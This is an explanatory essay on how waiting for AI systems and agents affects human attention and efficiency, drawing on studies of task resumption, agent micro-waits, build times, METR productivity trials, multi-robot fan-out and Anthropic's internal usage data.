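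In a hypothetical case, a hospital doctor selects an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys, reads through the order and signs it after 40 seconds. An AI system starts checking the patient's record when she selects the drug, and correctly recommends a lower dose.

| Advice arrives after | What has happened by then | What the advice can still change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The doctor is reading through the order | The dose, with a few clicks |
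| 55 seconds | She has signed and opened the next patient's record | The dose, if she goes back, replaces the order and alerts the pharmacy |
| 2 hours | A nurse has given the first dose | Only the later doses |

The advice is equally correct each time, but it is easiest to use before the signature. There are still chances to use it for a while afterward, though they take more work and carry more risk. So at 41 seconds the system should send the late warning to someone who can still act on it, such as the pharmacist, rather than discard it as a completion tool would.

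A reasoning model that needs 200 seconds to begin its answer would start more than two and a half minutes after the doctor had signed the order. The hospital could block the signature until the check is finished, but then every doctor would have to wait, including those whose orders are fine. It could also start the check when the doctor opens the record, before she has chosen a drug. The model might then answer in time, though it would have to consider several drugs she may never prescribe.

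Starting earlier doesn't help if the advice still appears at the wrong moment. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinical lead describes an alert about a critical test result that nobody has acknowledged for five days, which appears when a doctor is about to discharge the patient. A faster computer wouldn't solve this problem. "Is that the right place to do this? I don't think so", says the clinician, who thinks there are better places earlier in the patient's stay, but that those are noisy too.

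## Attention during the wait: staying, leaving and coming back

A programmer can ignore a late code completion and keep working, but during longer waits people often can't continue because their next step depends on the answer. Suppose the office worker has asked an agent to compare three suppliers' contracts. While she waits, she can idle (stay with the task without being able to advance it), switch (give another task her full attention until she comes back), or keep watch (do something else while checking on the agent every so often).

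*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a framework for how developers supervise coding agents, makes a related distinction between monitoring and waiting. A developer is monitoring if she observes what the agent is doing during a run, for example to catch errors. She is waiting if she leaves it to work while she steps away or does another task. Merely knowing that the agent is running doesn't count as monitoring. That makes sense for measuring supervision, but someone who writes an email while half expecting a question from her agent isn't free to concentrate on the email.

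### What a switch costs, step by step

Psychologists often use a theory called memory for goals (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) to explain why switching tasks hurts performance. A goal here is whatever a person intends to do next, even something as small as clicking a button. Each goal in memory has a level of activation, and the person acts on the most active one. A goal is more active if the person has thought about it recently or often.

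Suppose the worker is checking the notice period in one of the contracts when she opens her inbox. The theory describes what follows in four steps:

1. She stops thinking about the notice period, and that goal loses activation, quickly at first and then more slowly.
2. Her emails give her new goals, which are now more active. If they leave her some spare attention, she can bring the notice period back to mind now and then. This is called rehearsal, and it slows the fading.
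3. When she returns to the contract, the old goal may be too weak to come to mind unaided. A cue helps, such as a highlighted clause or a half-written sentence.
4. She remembers what she was doing and takes the next step. The time between her return and that step is the resumption lag.

The theory predicts that longer absences lead to longer resumption lags, but that each extra second adds less to the lag than the one before. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis tested this in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008) with students who programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking buttons. Every 3 to 7 seconds the recorder disappeared, and the students had to follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse until the recorder came back.

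In the first experiment, the interruptions lasted 3, 8 or 13 seconds. The twelve students took an average of 1.55 seconds to make their next click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when nothing interrupted them. Each interruption therefore cost 0.6 seconds on top of its own length. The second experiment extended the interruptions to 58 seconds, and the average lags closely followed this curve:

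resumption lag in seconds = 1.03 + 0.19 × natural logarithm of the interruption's length in seconds

This gives a lag of 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. The lag grows about as much between 3 and 13 seconds as it does between 13 and 58. Monk and colleagues concluded that the curve begins to level off at roughly 15 to 25 seconds. This fits Miller's guess that waiting longer does little further harm once attention has moved elsewhere.

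The levelling off may also explain why some earlier experiments found no effect of interruption length. In 1989, Gillie and Broadbent interrupted people playing a computer game for 30 seconds or for 2.75 minutes, and neither interruption made them play worse afterwards. Monk and colleagues point out that most of the fading would have happened within 30 seconds, and that the earlier experiments measured performance on the whole task rather than the resumption lag. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the effect can be too small to show up in performance on the whole task.

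A lag of under two seconds matters little after a one-minute wait, but the students' task was easier to resume than the worker's. They only had to remember which button came next, with the details of the programme they were recording on a card in view, while she has to recall which clauses she has compared and what she made of them. The formula gives a lag of 2.5 seconds for a 40-minute agent run, which is hard to believe for someone returning to a half-finished report. The experiments stopped at one minute, so they are better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the length of the lag at work.

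Monk and colleagues also excluded mistakes when they calculated the lags. In the second experiment, the students resumed with the wrong step after 2% of the 3-second interruptions but 10% of those lasting 38 or 58 seconds. At work, such a mistake could do far more harm than a two-second delay, for example if a worker skips a contract because she thinks she has already checked it.

### What she does while away, and what she finds when she returns

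The demands of the other task also matter. In their third experiment, Monk and colleagues compared an empty pause, the aeroplane task and a memory test that left little room for rehearsal. Longer interruptions lengthened the resumption lag by an amount that depended on how demanding the interrupting task was. Students resumed with the wrong step after 5 to 7% of the memory-test interruptions, compared with 1 to 3% for the other two.

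Hodgetts and Jones report a similar result in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, which used a puzzle that people solve by planning a sequence of moves. People took longer to resume after longer interruptions and after more complex ones. So glancing at a colleague's message during a wait probably does less harm than writing a difficult reply.

In another series of experiments with the same puzzle, Hodgetts and Jones found that people resumed more quickly if they had a brief opportunity to take in visual cues before the interruption, and more slowly if those cues had changed in the meantime.

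This second result could be a particular problem with agents. A letter normally looks the same after a phone call, but an agent may have rewritten the document that the worker was using as her reminder. She then has to find out what the agent has done as well as remember what she was doing, and memory for goals explains only the remembering. Hodgetts and Jones didn't study AI tools, so this is an inference. Before turning to something else, the worker could take the easy precaution of writing down what to check in the result.

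### Why people leave even when it slows them down

Katidioti and Taatgen's *Choice in Multitasking* (2014) suggests that people often switch tasks during short waits, even if switching hurts their performance. In the experiment, 21 participants looked up information to answer emails, much as customer service staff do, and could choose when to deal with incoming chat messages.

When people had to wait during the email task, they switched to the chat more often at moments when they still had information to remember for the email. Those who switched were slower than if they had waited. About half the time they also forgot the information, which slowed them down further.

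Katidioti and Taatgen argue that people switch tasks when they have spare mental capacity, without working out whether switching will save time. A delay frees some of that capacity, and people use it for the chat. The work was close to an office job, so the finding probably applies to someone waiting for an AI with her inbox open. It may apply less well to someone with nothing else demanding her attention, since the chat was a constant alternative.

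Deciding to leave may also take some effort. *What Happens When We Switch Tasks* (Katidioti, Borst and Taatgen, 2014) measured pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. People's pupils widened several seconds before they switched tasks voluntarily, which the paper attributes to the decision itself. The resumption lag doesn't include this effort, because it starts only when the person returns.

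### Where the 23 minutes come from

Some articles on productivity give a much larger estimate of the time lost to switching, claiming that people need 23 minutes and 15 seconds to regain their focus after an interruption. NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) describes seeing the figure used to argue for an app, and questions what "fully" regaining focus means. If someone has recovered 95% of her focus after a minute, the time she takes to recover the rest hardly matters. A notice on UC Irvine's website about a Forbes article also gives over 23 minutes as the time people need "to fully regain focus".

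If this were true, someone who switched tasks during three AI waits in an hour would never be fully focused. The number comes from research by Gloria Mark, who works at that university, but it measures how long people took to return to interrupted work. Mark told Gallup that her team had followed 36 managers, financial analysts, software developers, engineers and project leaders for three days each, timing everything they did to the second. People returned to 81.9% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds.

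That average measures the whole absence, including the interruption and anything else the person did before returning. Mark (2008), in *The Challenges of Multitasking*, adds that people worked on an average of 1.92 other projects in between, and that the calculation leaves out work interrupted during the last hour of the day. Someone who left a report for two useful conversations lasting 23 minutes in total, then resumed writing within five seconds, would closely match the average, so it doesn't measure how long people need to concentrate again.

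When Mark's team calculated how long people stayed with a project, they repeated the calculation ignoring interruptions of two minutes or less. They assumed rather than found that people should be able to reorient themselves after interruptions that short. Many waits for an AI are shorter than two minutes.

The study does give other reasons to take switching seriously. People caused 44% of their interruptions themselves, and they told the researchers that reorienting was a burden. Mark also describes an experiment in which people dealt with emails with or without interruptions. With interruptions, they wrote less and spent less time on the emails themselves, which would look like a benefit if only time were measured, but they reported more stress, frustration and effort.

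The field study also shows that people rarely go straight back to what they were doing. For someone waiting for an AI, this could matter more than the resumption lag. If she starts two other tasks during a one-minute wait, she may not read the answer for 15 minutes, even if she then resumes the original task immediately.

### Waits of about a minute

Pu and colleagues study what they call "micro-waits", agent runs that are too long to watch and too short for another serious task. In twelve interviews, they asked people to describe their two or three most recent waits, which is more reliable than asking what people usually do.

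Ten of the twelve participants said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the running record of the agent's steps hard to follow, and watching it often felt like a waste of time. One participant regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

Leaving wasn't satisfying either. Eleven people had switched to other work and seven had turned to their phones or social media, often for longer than they intended. Some wanted to plan their next request while they waited, but the only place to do so was a new chat, which lacked the context of the task. A few started another agent just to gather that context again.

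Pu and colleagues therefore built Sidecar, the second chat window mentioned earlier. It sits next to the agent's chat and has access to the running task, so the user can ask it questions or draft her next instruction without disturbing the agent. It also lists choices the agent has made without being asked and suggests ideas to explore.

Sixteen people tested Sidecar. Eight made short promotional videos and eight built small web tools, all with commercial AI systems. Each person did one task with Sidecar and one without, for about 15 minutes each, and the order varied. The researchers told them to do whatever they would normally do while waiting. The ratings in the table are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

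| | Without the side chat | With the side chat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of waits | 56 | 63 |
| Median length of a wait | 76 s | 72 s |
| Waits in which the person left the tab | 26 (46%) | 7 (11%) |
| Share of waiting time spent in other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| "My attention drifted away from the task while waiting" | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt progress on the task during the wait | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

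Participants stayed closer to the task with the side chat, according to both their behaviour and their ratings. The tab counts probably exaggerate the difference, though. Without Sidecar, two participants opened another tab to work on their own videos, for instance to think up a name for the restaurant. They could have done this work in Sidecar without leaving. The counts could also miss distractions, since someone who picked up her phone while the agent's tab stayed open counted as having stayed.

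Part of the higher mental demand was useful effort on the task itself, and six participants discovered unwanted decisions early enough to step in while the agent was still working. But participants also spent effort working out what the suggestions meant and how they related to the main chat. One participant was still following up a suggestion when another seemed about to appear, and described a loop of thinking further and further ahead. Participants were also still learning to use the tool, which may have added to the demand.

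The evidence supports the claim that the side chat helped people stay with the task and feel they were making progress. It is less clear that it improved the work. Participants rated their own success about the same with and without it, and Pu and colleagues report no measure of the quality of the videos and web tools. Participants also didn't feel that they understood the agent significantly better with the side chat.

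All sixteen participants worked at one large technology company and already used agents regularly. Each took part in a single session of about an hour, working on assigned tasks in which they had little at stake. Five mentioned the novelty of the tool. People doing their own work might use more of their waits for related tasks, but they might also leave more often because they have colleagues and deadlines. Pu and colleagues suspect that attention is even more scattered in everyday work, since participants shopped and sent texts even while being observed, but only a longer trial at work could establish whether this is true.

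### Keeping watch on two tasks

Memory-for-goals theory describes a person who leaves one task, does another and comes back. Pu and colleagues think this doesn't quite fit work with agents, because an agent may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. Someone who leaves still has to keep track of the run, and one participant said, "Your vigilance is everywhere". Six participants, including this one, described a second interruption as a result, when they had to drop the side task to attend to the agent.

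Keeping watch probably helps people remember the original goal, because each check is a chance to rehearse it. But each check also interrupts the side task, so returning to that task involves a resumption lag too. This makes keeping watch a poor way to do demanding work, though it may be fine for simple tasks such as deleting old emails.

The display affects how people divide their attention. Participants switched away much more in the video task, which showed little more than a spinner, than in the web task, where they could watch the code and the agent's steps accumulate. One participant used a phone but left the agent visible on the computer screen. In Monk and colleagues' terms, quick glances at a suspended task can act as reminders.

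A reliable notification could replace much of this checking. In *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, Trafton and Harrison (2023) extend the theory to remembering to do something later, and model how something a person sees can bring an earlier intention back to mind. If the worker gets a signal when the comparison is ready, she doesn't have to keep reminding herself to look. The signal would also have to cover questions and failures, or she would still need to check whether the agent had got stuck. Like checking, the signal would interrupt her side task, but only once.

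### Why unpredictable length makes waiting harder

If an agent's run always takes 10 minutes, a worker can process a stack of invoices that also takes 10 minutes and return as the run ends. If half of the runs take 1 minute and the other half take 19, the average is still 10. But if she does the invoices every time, the results of the short runs sit unread for 9 minutes, and she returns 9 minutes before the long runs end. If she knew which kind of run to expect, she could stay for the short ones and do another task after the invoices during the long ones.

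Software developers have faced this problem for years with builds, in which a computer turns source code into a working program and often tests it. A build can take from seconds to hours, and the developer may be unable to continue until it finishes. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 4* (2023), by Ciera Jaspan and Collin Green, examines how developers at Google respond to these waits.

For two weeks, Jaspan and Green asked developers at the start of a build how long they expected it to take and what they did while waiting. According to a summary by DX, a newsletter on developer productivity, developers chose what to do based on how long they expected to wait. They might review a short piece of a colleague's code during a wait of a few minutes, or go to lunch during an hour's wait. But they regularly guessed wrong, so they came back too late or had to interrupt what they were doing.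 Jaspan and Green concluded that companies can help developers by making builds more predictable, even if they can't make them faster.

Knowing how long a wait will last seems to help people choose what to do rather than remember where they were. In one of Hodgetts and Jones's experiments, as described by Monk and colleagues, some people knew in advance whether an interruption would last 6 or 18 seconds, but they didn't resume any faster. They couldn't choose how to spend that time, whereas someone waiting for a build or an agent can, and a forecast would be useful for making that choice.

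Jaspan and Green also looked for a build length beyond which developers leave the task, but found none. Every reduction in build time made developers more likely to stay and quicker to return, although longer builds needed proportionally larger cuts. Other research suggests a limit. *The Cost of Downgrading Build Systems* (2025) cites a study by Hilton and colleagues in which developers wanted builds to take no more than ten minutes. One organisation in *Uncovering the Benefits and Challenges of Continuous Integration Practices* (2021) typically keeps its builds within ten minutes, partly so that developers don't have to switch tasks.

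These findings can both be right, because ten minutes is what developers say they will accept, while Google's records show what they did. Each developer may also have their own limit. If one leaves after 20 seconds and another after three minutes, the average across thousands of people will change smoothly even though each person's behaviour changes abruptly. Averaging could hide Miller's steps in the same way.

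Google also tested the effect of slightly faster builds by moving 15% of developers to better machines without telling them. The median developer's builds became only a few seconds shorter, but Jaspan and Green (2024), in *Measuring Developer Productivity*, report that both the activity records and the developers' own ratings improved.

According to DX's summary, developers with the better machines didn't change their behaviour for two months. In the third month, they ran one more build a week, submitted 24 more lines of code and completed small and medium-sized changes 14% faster in elapsed time. Jaspan and Green thought that developers needed time to adapt to the shorter waits. If so, an hour-long experiment, such as the test of Sidecar, could miss some of the changes that occur as people get used to a tool.

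This is strong evidence about people at work, because the developers were doing their own jobs and didn't know about the change. It transfers only partly to agents, because a build follows fixed steps, doesn't stop to ask what the developer meant, and is easier to forecast. Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict from early signs how long agent runs would last, but the predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to be overestimates. They suspect that agents are harder to predict because they try different approaches and sometimes go back to an earlier step.

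A long wait can be easier to handle than a short one if the person plans to be away. One developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI has made possible for developers, describes handing a task to an agent before a meeting and reviewing the results afterwards. Another used to do one thing at a time and now does two or three while waiting for AI, which may or may not save time overall. Some of the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) had agents that ran for 15 to 25 minutes, long enough to do substantial other work. A run that could last either one minute or twenty is harder to plan around.

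Faster models may not eliminate that case. An engineer writing on jmmv.dev (2021) observed that build times creep back up after every improvement until they reach the limit of what developers will tolerate. Something similar could happen with agents if people give faster ones larger tasks. Pu and colleagues expect some jobs to shrink from minutes to seconds, and others to shrink from hours to minutes and become new micro-waits.

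### Leaving some waits empty

People need breaks, and a wait is a convenient time to take one, so an unused wait is not necessarily a loss. Pu and colleagues cite research in which people spent about 60% of their naturally occurring waiting time on leisure, and other work suggesting that very short breaks can support well-being and sustained attention. One of their interviewees welcomed help during waits but added that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system".

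Mental demand rose with Sidecar, which matters if people also use waits to rest. A worker who waits for an agent thirty times a day could use each wait to review its decisions and plan ahead, but she would lose thirty pauses. After a demanding morning, looking out of the window for a minute may help more with the next task than another suggestion would. Nobody in the Sidecar study had to keep up the extra effort for a whole day, so the study can't show at what point filling the waits becomes tiring.

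An empty wait isn't always restful, however. Several of Pu and colleagues' interviewees didn't think their time on phones and social media was well spent, and those who switched away often ended up neither fully resting nor fully working. In the Sidecar study, ten of the sixteen participants weren't quite happy with how they spent the waits when they didn't have the side chat. One had checked messages and shopped online, which felt productive but added up to "stress or noise".

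Keeping watch may be part of the reason. Someone who checks every twenty seconds whether the agent needs her input is still on duty, even if she is looking at holiday photos. This suggests that she can take a real break only if she can stop checking, for example because the agent will alert her when it needs input and a reply five minutes late does no harm. Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether people recovered during their waits, so the case for leaving some waits empty rests mainly on research about breaks in general.

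## Efficiency: the time to a usable result, for one task and for several

A slow answer holds up the work, but so does a fast answer that turns out to be useless. Time per accepted result, which counts all the human time up to a usable answer, takes both into account. For someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, the average is:

time per accepted result = (prompting + waiting + checking) ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

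An attempt is one request and its answer. Dividing the time per attempt by the chance of success accounts for retries. A person needs two attempts on average if half succeed, and 1.25 if 80% succeed.

Suppose the office worker wants a summary of a customer's dispute with the company, with the right dates and amounts. She needs a minute to write the request and two minutes to check the answer against the file. A fast model answers in 10 seconds and gets 50% of these summaries right, while a slow one takes two minutes and gets 80% right. The numbers are invented.

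| | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 60 s | 60 s |
| Waiting | 10 s | 120 s |
| Checking | 120 s | 120 s |
| One attempt | 190 s | 300 s |
| Chance of success | 50% | 80% |
| Time per accepted result | 380 s | 375 s |

The slow model takes twelve times as long to answer, but her total time per accepted summary is almost the same, at 375 seconds compared with 380 for the fast model. With the slow model she waits 150 seconds instead of 20, but she spends 225 seconds on prompting and checking instead of 360. The totals would be equal if the slow model took 124 seconds to answer.

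The time to a usable summary varies more with the fast model, which the averages don't show. In half of cases, she has a usable summary from the fast model after 190 seconds, while the slow model is still on its first attempt. After ten minutes, though, she has one in 96% of cases with the slow model and in about 88% with the fast one, which might be reason enough for someone with a deadline to prefer the slow model.

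Reducing the wait is also the least promising way to improve the fast model. Instant answers would save her 20 seconds per accepted summary. Shortening each check by 30 seconds would save 60 seconds, and raising the success rate from 50% to 60% would save 63 seconds.

### When a retry isn't a fresh start

The formula assumes that retries are independent, meaning that each attempt has the same chance of success no matter how many have failed before. It also assumes that every attempt takes equally long. Neither assumption holds exactly in real work, and the resulting errors can favour either model.

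The cause of a failed attempt is often still present on the next try. For example, the file may lack a page, or the model may misread a particular kind of invoice. If the chance of success halves after a first failure, the fast model takes 570 seconds per accepted summary and the slow one takes 450. This drop in success adds the most time for models that fail often, because more of their results depend on retries.

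A fast, unreliable model works best, however, when its mistakes are easy to spot and quick to fix. If the worker needs only 30 seconds to reject a wrong summary but still needs two minutes to approve a right one, the fast model takes 290 seconds and the slow one about 353. The fast model also benefits when a retry needs only a one-line correction instead of a new request.

Time per accepted result also counts results that the person accepted but that may be wrong. A worker who checks each result for 20 seconds instead of two minutes lowers her time per accepted result, even if she misses more mistakes. Comparisons between models therefore need an independent check of the accepted results.

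### What if she does something else while waiting?

So far the whole wait has counted as lost time. If she spends half of the slow model's two minutes answering other emails that she had to answer anyway, she loses only the other 60 seconds, plus the resumption lag, which is the time she needs to find her place again when she returns to the summary.

With a lag of 30 seconds, the slow model's time per accepted result falls from 375 seconds to about 338. With a lag of 75 seconds, it rises to about 394, longer than if she had idled or used the fast model. Leaving saves time only if the lag is shorter than the time she puts to use, here 60 seconds.

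Nobody has measured well how long office workers who use AI take to resume a task. If they resume within about two seconds, as the students in Monk and colleagues' study did, doing other work during even part of a wait is worthwhile. If they first have to reread a page of the file, it may not be.

Time per accepted result includes only the time the worker spends on the task. If she gets absorbed in her emails and comes back 15 minutes later, those minutes count as time spent on email and don't add to the time recorded for the summary. But the customer gets the answer 15 minutes later, so a company that promises quick replies should also measure elapsed time.

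### How much of the work was waiting in early 2025

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial that measured something close to time per accepted result (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for years. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers reported all the time they spent, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for afterwards.

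The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected to be 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed AI had made them 20% faster, so people's impressions are evidently not a reliable measure of how much time a tool saves.

The researchers labelled what the developers were doing in screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. In 44 recorded tasks with AI allowed, the developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI output and about 9% reviewing and cleaning it up. For an average two-hour task, that is about 5 minutes of waiting and 11 minutes of reviewing and cleanup.

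Waiting can therefore explain only part of the slowdown. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, waiting would take up 4% of the longer time, or just under 5 minutes, so instant answers would have removed about a quarter of the difference. Unreliable answers probably mattered more, since the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and all said they had to modify the code it wrote.

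The 4% may underestimate the time lost to waiting. The developers also spent somewhat more time idle, with nothing happening on the screen, when they could use AI, and some of that time could have been spent waiting. One developer spent his waits on Twitter. Another said that larger changes took the AI a couple of minutes, while a third was "never waiting for more than like 20 seconds". Becker and colleagues list delay among the factors whose effect on the slowdown is unclear.

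The developers were professionals doing their own work, so the trial is more relevant to the workplace than most of the evidence on delay. But the way they worked is now mostly outdated. They mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor, one task at a time, and the AI usually answered quickly enough for them to stay and wait.

### Why the same measurement stopped working

METR could no longer time tasks this way in its second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran.

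For example, a developer instructs an agent for 5 minutes, lets it run for 20 and checks the result for 10. During the run, she spends 15 minutes on another bug and 5 watching the progress display. The task took 15 minutes if she counts only instructing and checking, 20 if she adds the time she spent watching, and 35 by the clock. Time per accepted result would be 20 minutes plus the resumption lag, but she can report that only if she tracks every switch between tasks.

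METR had a bigger problem with missing tasks, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The remaining data suggest that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both estimates are compatible with a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

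Another METR analysis uses 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026, instead of asking people how long their work took. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The time with AI was the total of all ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, and each window counted only once even if the person was using several agents.

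By this method, METR found that work with AI took between about a thirteenth and two thirds of the time it would have taken without it, depending on the person. The staff member who saved the most time ran an average of 2.32 agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. That fits the idea that people gain a lot by using one agent while they wait for another. But only that person did so to any great extent, and their tasks may also have suited agents unusually well.

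The method doesn't count long waits as time spent. If someone sends an instruction at 9:01 and the next one at 9:26, the window from 9:10 to 9:20 is left out, whether they were working on something else, staring at the screen or reading the agent's code. This makes the savings look larger for people whose agents run for a long time between messages, and the total may also omit some of the time they spend checking the agent's work.

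METR regards the figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because the language model tended to overestimate how long the work would have taken people without AI, and because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. In one sample of eight finished pieces of work, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. METR still concludes that its first trial may have understated what AI can do, because the developers worked on one issue at a time.

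### How many agents one person can keep busy

Robotics researchers faced this question two decades earlier. A robot that can work alone for a while leaves its operator with free time, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) note in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that the trend was to use that time to operate more robots.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long the operator can ignore it before its performance drops too low. Interaction time is how long she needs to set it going again. The number of robots that one person can operate at the same time is called fan-out, the term that Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used in their title. Applied to AI agents, the formula is:

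fan-out = run time ÷ attention time + 1

Run time is how long the agent works by itself, and attention time is how long the person needs to check its result and give it the next task. If an agent runs for 8 minutes and needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can keep busy, is 5. While one agent runs, the person has time to attend to four others before the first is ready again.

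Fan-out determines who benefits from faster agents. The table shows how many results a person can get in an hour, assuming every result is usable and all runs take the same time. In the last column, runs still take 8 minutes, but each result needs half as much attention.

| Agents in use | 8 min run, 2 min attention | 4 min run, 2 min attention | 8 min run, 1 min attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 6.7 |
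| 3 | 18 | 30 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Halving the run time raises output by two thirds for someone with three agents, because she has attention to spare. It doesn't help someone with ten agents, who is already busy every minute of the hour and can't deal with more than 30 results at 2 minutes each. Her agents would finish sooner, but their results would sit longer before she got to them. Faster checking would raise her output, though it would hardly help the person with three agents.

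By the same reasoning, the slow model, nearly tied with the fast one on a single task, is more efficient when the worker alternates between two summaries. Each attempt takes her 180 seconds of prompting and checking, and the model runs for 120 seconds, so she never has to wait. Each accepted summary then takes 225 seconds of her time, or about 263 if she needs 30 seconds to find her place at every switch, compared with 380 for the fast model. The slow model remains more efficient as long as finding her place takes less than 124 seconds, because that time replaces the 120-second wait.

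### Why the formula promises too much

Fan-out is an upper limit, and experiments with robots suggest how far people fall short of it. One reason is that agents don't finish at regular intervals. Sometimes three are ready at once, and at other times the person has nothing to do. If run time and attention time both vary randomly around their averages (following an exponential distribution), five agents yield about 24 results an hour instead of 30.

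*Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports that a robot learning a test-tube task needed a person to step in for 42 seconds during 1,365 seconds of practice. At that rate, ten such robots would take up an average of 31% of one operator's time. The paper warns that this average does not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot has to wait.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting to the formula for how many drones one person can supervise. A drone may wait because the operator is working on its problem, is busy with another drone, or hasn't yet realized that something has changed. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a set of slides on that paper, calls these interaction, queue and situation-awareness wait times.

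In a simulation, including the waits cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. This cause alone still cut the number by 36% in a highly automated system, where the operator steps in only when something goes wrong. A 67% cut would reduce a fan-out of five to less than two.

The loss should usually be smaller for office work with agents, because a finished summary stays as it is, whereas a drone that waits too long can crash. But the drone operators' main difficulty also applies to office work. Someone who returns to the fourth of five agents has to recall what she asked for, what it has done and what she had doubts about. This takes attention, so the resumption lag counts as attention time. If it adds 30 seconds to the 2 minutes in the example, fan-out falls from 5 to 4.2, and she can deal with at most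 24 results an hour, however many agents she runs.

Measured limits for robots vary with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes experiments by Olsen and Wood in which people sent simulated robots to search an area, and adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight. The same paper found no such plateau in some tasks. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites research in which one operator could command between eight and twelve robots. These numbers are not estimates for AI agents, whose results differ from each other and often take much longer to check than a robot's position on a map.

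Working at the limit may also be unwise. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams of operators who shared a group of robots, and their simulations suggest that operators may be more effective below maximum capacity. A worker with several agents can use some slack to look into a result that seems odd without holding up the others.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If an expert's 2 minutes of attention start a 16-minute run instead of an 8-minute one, her fan-out rises from 5 to 9. But she will probably need longer to check the extra work, and if her attention time also doubles, her fan-out returns to 5.

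### When the agents wait for the person

Anthropic, which gives agents a large part of its work, has studied its own staff. For *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined usage records, employment data and interviews with 17 employees. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed themselves were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked. The researchers conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

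*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the agent spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive Claude sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, the agent would run for 12 minutes of an hour-long session. An agent twice as fast would shorten the session by 6 minutes, or 10%, if the person took as long as before to respond.

The figure doesn't measure how long the people waited. Someone with ten agents that each run for 4 minutes and then need 2 minutes of attention never waits, and each agent is idle 80% of the time. But the share is also 80% for someone with one agent who waits 45 seconds for it (the median The Decoder gave for Claude Code in January) and then takes 3 minutes to read the result and type a reply. She spends a fifth of her time waiting, so a faster agent would help her.

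Other findings make it likely that many employees at Anthropic are closer to the first situation. The study estimated how long people would need to read everything their agents write, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results: 12 hours a week for marketing and communications, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours, so the engineers must be checking most of the output in other ways, such as with tests or agents that review other agents, or not checking it at all.

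Managing agents also takes time. Employees increasingly use their sessions for what the study calls meta-work, such as planning for several agents at once or building tools to monitor them. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that its share rose from 10% to 22%. Meta-work is easy to leave out of time per accepted result because it belongs to no single task, but a company that wants to know how much human time its agents require has to divide the time spent on meta-work among all the tasks.

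Agents also compete for a person's attention regardless of how important their requests are. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compares them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. If every signal looks equally urgent, the person has to open each one to see how important it is, which adds to the attention time.

This has happened at Anthropic, where people get far more agent work than they can read and the speed of the agents is no longer what mainly limits them. The study offers some evidence that output rose as a result. It compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and the adopters added much more code. Engineers later deleted or reversed agent-written code about as often as handwritten code.

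The study can't show how common this is. Anthropic makes the product, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the engineers chose when to adopt agents, the company tripled in size within a year, and outsiders can't check the results because Anthropic released no raw data. The summary also says that the study calculated employees' hours as headcount times 40, which makes the agents' share look larger if people work longer weeks. The agents' hours exclude waits of more than 30 minutes, but if they include shorter ones, some of the six hours were idle.

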